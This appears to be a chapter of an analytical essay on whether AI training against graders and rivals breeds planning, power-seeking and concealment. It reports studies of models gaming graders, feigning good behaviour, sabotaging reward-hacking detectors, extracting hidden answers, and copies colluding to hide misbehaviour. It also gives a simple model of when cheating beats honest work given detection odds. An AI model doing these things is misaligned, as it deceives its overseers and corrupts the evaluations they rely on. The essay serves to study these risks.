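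Thorstad (2026), the most thorough of the doubters, accepts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that power would help with many goals but denies that we can infer from this what agents will do. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support fears of catastrophe, the argument has to show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim.

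Thorstad also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. If an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and every ordering of the rewards is equally likely, then something other than shutdown is best nine times out of ten. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a set of linked states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 90 states, it contains the best state 91% of the time (90 out of 99). By the same reasoning, the agent will probably go to Dreamland, and making AI safe would be easy. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike, but that would mean the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

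This objection seems sound against arguments that count reward functions. It is weaker against the argument from long tasks, because developers do not choose rewards at random. They reward a system for finishing its work, which it cannot do if someone shuts it down halfway. Whether it learns to avoid shutdown then depends on whether training also rewards it for stopping when told to.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that power is a convergent goal in a precise sense, but that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, an agent might have to choose between a large sum of money and a laboratory that no money could buy. Each would let it do things the other wouldn't, so which gives it more power depends on its goals. The ranking becomes clearer when one option offers near-absolute power, since that would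 serve almost any goal. If Tarsney is right, we can infer little from instrumental convergence about a system that repairs software today, and more about a future system that could take control of a great deal.

Experiments have shown, more narrowly, that an agent can come to pursue a useful means as an end. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In new worlds with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. This resembles Ngo's conjecture that agents might come to want resources for their own sake, and the agent had no competitors. Thorstad replies that such cases involve very simple systems, and that any current language model could explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's answer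 about what it would do is weak evidence of how it will act when a reward depends on its actions.

### The grader

Solitary tasks could therefore promote planning and securing useful resources, but they give a system no obvious reason to model others, conceal anything or adapt to others' predictions of its behavior. Training complicates this, because a model earns its reward only when a grader approves, whereas fruit feeds a monkey no matter what anyone thinks of how the monkey found it. The grader may be a set of tests, a person, or a program that predicts what people would approve of.

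Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and learns to close its eyes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as unhackable if raising a system's average score on it can never lower the average true reward. The paper proves that if the system may act in any way, including at random, a proxy can meet this standard only if either the proxy or the true reward never varies. When both vary, some change in behavior can therefore raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward, though the theorem doesn't show that training will find it.

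A simple model shows when it might. Suppose a system can solve a task honestly with probability $h$, or cheat and pass unless the grader notices, which happens with probability $d$. A pass earns 1, an honest failure earns 0 and detected cheating loses $k$. Cheating pays when

$$(1-d) - kd > h, \quad \text{or} \quad d < \frac{1-h}{1+k}$$

| Chance of solving the task honestly | Detection needed, no penalty | Detection needed, penalty of 1 |
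|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% |

On easy tasks, honest work can be the better strategy even when the grader is careless. The incentive to cheat is strongest on the hardest tasks, where people are often least able to check the answer. Penalties help only if the grader catches cheating often enough.

### Fruit or opponent?

A fixed set of tests is more like an ecological problem, such as foraging for fruit, than a social one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes the reward function as "a static object that has no way of responding" to attempts to game it. A system can find a loophole in it by chance, without modelling anyone.

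Exploiting a human grader involves knowing what people overlook and what they like to hear. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* considers a hypothetical company that trains a very capable model on human feedback and takes only the obvious safety measures. It compares the model to a student who knows how a professor's political views affect the marks. If the grader holds a false belief, the model scores higher by agreeing with it than by correcting it. Such a grader rewards modelling others and some concealment, even if it never learns.

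The grader becomes more like an opponent when developers find a loophole and repair it. In the simple model, a repair makes one kind of cheating more likely to be detected but leaves other kinds as rewarding as before. If the system sometimes tries a subtler cheat, training will now reinforce that one. Cotra argues that better graders would only change which strategies work, because more thoughtful people would still have weaknesses. If developers set up artificial temptations and punished the model for giving in, it would benefit from learning to tell which ones were artificial. Complete honesty could at best earn as much reward as strategic behaviour, and only if deception never earned more during training.

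*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) is less pessimistic. It distinguishes gaming a flawed measure of success from tampering with the process that computes the reward. It notes that better measures can in principle solve the gaming, but describes whether they can in practice as one of the biggest open questions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests turning the grader into an agent that actively searches for cases where the system's high score is undeserved. This would deliberately create an arms race between deception and detection, and the paper adds that the checking agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks.

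The definition of a hostile environment fits the grader's position better than the system's, since a system that cheats gains by making its scores unreliable. Such a system misleads the grader as a cuckoo misleads a reed warbler. However, developers also gain by keeping some things from the system. They hide test answers, and they may plant loopholes to see whether the system uses them. In training, the system can therefore face cues that developers have deliberately made ambiguous, like the cues in Sterelny's translucent environments.

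The likeness between graders and warblers fails in two ways. The people who build a grader want the system to succeed, whereas a warbler gains nothing when a cuckoo does well. If the system can do the work honestly, both sides get what they need, so they conflict only on tasks where cheating is easier. Developers can also change the system itself, whereas a warbler can throw out an egg but can't alter the next cuckoo. They can return to an earlier version of a model, retrain it, or change the instructions so that a particular shortcut no longer counts as cheating. But this power depends on what they can detect. Training against detected cheating makes detected cheating rarer whether the model becomes more honest or better at hiding.

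### What models have done to their graders

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that language models trained against a program that predicts human ratings have produced text that the program rated very highly but people rated poorly. This can happen without any strategy on the model's part, because training reinforces whatever text the program overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the problem becomes systemic once models can reason about how they are evaluated.

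The most direct experiment on where such behaviour leads came from Anthropic. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in invented documents or in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own production training that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded:

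- When they asked it simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about pretending to be well behaved in about half of its responses.
- When they gave it work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.
- Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

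The model's misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90% when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, although it still cheated almost all the time. The reward and the cheating were much the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain why the model became deceptive elsewhere. A likely explanation is that human writing associates cheating with untrustworthy people, and a model rewarded for forbidden cheating takes on more of that character. This is good evidence that a solitary task with a flawed grader can promote concealment, even without a rival. But the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating worked, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident.

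METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, met the problem from the grader's side in June 2026. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) counted as cheating any attempt to exploit bugs in the test environment or use a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

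| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | too long to measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The longest is about 24 times the shortest, so a high score on long tasks may reflect skill at finding loopholes as well as skill at the intended work. The result also shows that a model can evidently understand a rule without following it, which bears on Thorstad's claim that language models understand instructions too well to exploit badly specified goals. METR notes, however, that the wording of the task can affect how often models cheat.

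OpenAI also told METR of incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, and said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI tries to reduce that risk by not training against the model's written reasoning. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. In August, Greenblatt (2026) summarised an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. He reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July had also worked together to mislead the program that scored them.

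These findings concern finished or nearly finished models, whose training is largely secret. They show that models cheat and sometimes conceal it, but not whether fixing the graders made the models better at cheating.

### How far the animal evidence carries over

Unlike animals that grow up alone, such as octopuses, a language model first learns from a large share of everything people have written. Cotra argues that predicting many kinds of text with high accuracy pushes a model to learn general principles, including an intuitive psychology, and not just crude statistics. If so, a model can already predict what a grader will believe when it begins its first solitary task. The dispute over whether social or ecological complexity created the ability to model others is therefore partly irrelevant to language models, which may have acquired it from human social life through text. Later training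 may mainly determine when they use it. The Anthropic experiment is consistent with this, since changing the instructions altered behaviour far from the training task.

Animals also need food to fuel their brains, which is why rivalry failed to enlarge brains in the energy model of human evolution. This obstacle largely disappears for a neural network whose size developers fix before training, because learning another skill doesn't increase its energy use. An arms race between AI systems might therefore last longer than one between animals. A model could also keep track of a faint sign that it is being tested, even if the sign matters on only one task in a thousand, whereas a jellyfish with a weak sensor may do better without the sensor. But developers do pay for computing, and they can train a model to reason briefly. The size of the network also limits what it can store. Nobody has tested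 how these limits compare with those on a brain.

Selection also works differently in solitary training. An animal's trick loses its value once its rivals have it too, but a correct proof earns the same reward however many other models can produce it. The tasks don't get harder as models improve unless developers write harder problems and close loopholes. This makes developers more like breeders than like an environment. Breeders can favour docility even where cunning would help an animal survive, and developers can likewise favour honesty, but both select for what they can observe. A breeder who rewards dogs for looking calm may get calm dogs, because the dogs don't know what the breeder is looking for. A capable language model may know what its developers are looking for, so it could appear honest without being so.

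Hard winters selected for better spatial memory in chickadees, but there is little sign that this selection made the birds more versatile. AI training may differ here too, because developers train one model on thousands of kinds of task. Abilities that help with many of them, such as planning and recovering from mistakes, therefore have a better chance of becoming general. This is plausible, but it depends on the variety of the tasks and applies more to problem-solving than to dealing with others.

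### Passive tasks, graders, partners and rivals

The table separates what experiments on AI systems have found from what researchers infer:

| Source of pressure | Found in experiments | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Passive tasks | A simple agent pursued a useful means (keys) at the expense of the end (chests) | Planning and recovery over long tasks; seeking power, which is disputed |
| Graders | Exploiting loopholes; in one study, pretence and sabotage in other settings | Repairs lead to subtler cheating |
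| Cooperative partners | Punishing those who overuse a shared resource; helping relatives | Planning and concealment where interests partly conflict, and little strategy where they coincide |
| Rivals | A succession of new tactics; more varied attacks and stronger defences | Understanding of particular opponents; strategic habits that carry over to other settings |

The rows overlap because all these experiments, including hide-and-seek, also had a grader. Nobody has trained copies of one model for the same length of time under each of the four conditions and then tested them for planning, modelling others and concealment in unfamiliar settings. For language models, the test would also need a copy with no further training, because the model may have learned some of these habits from text.
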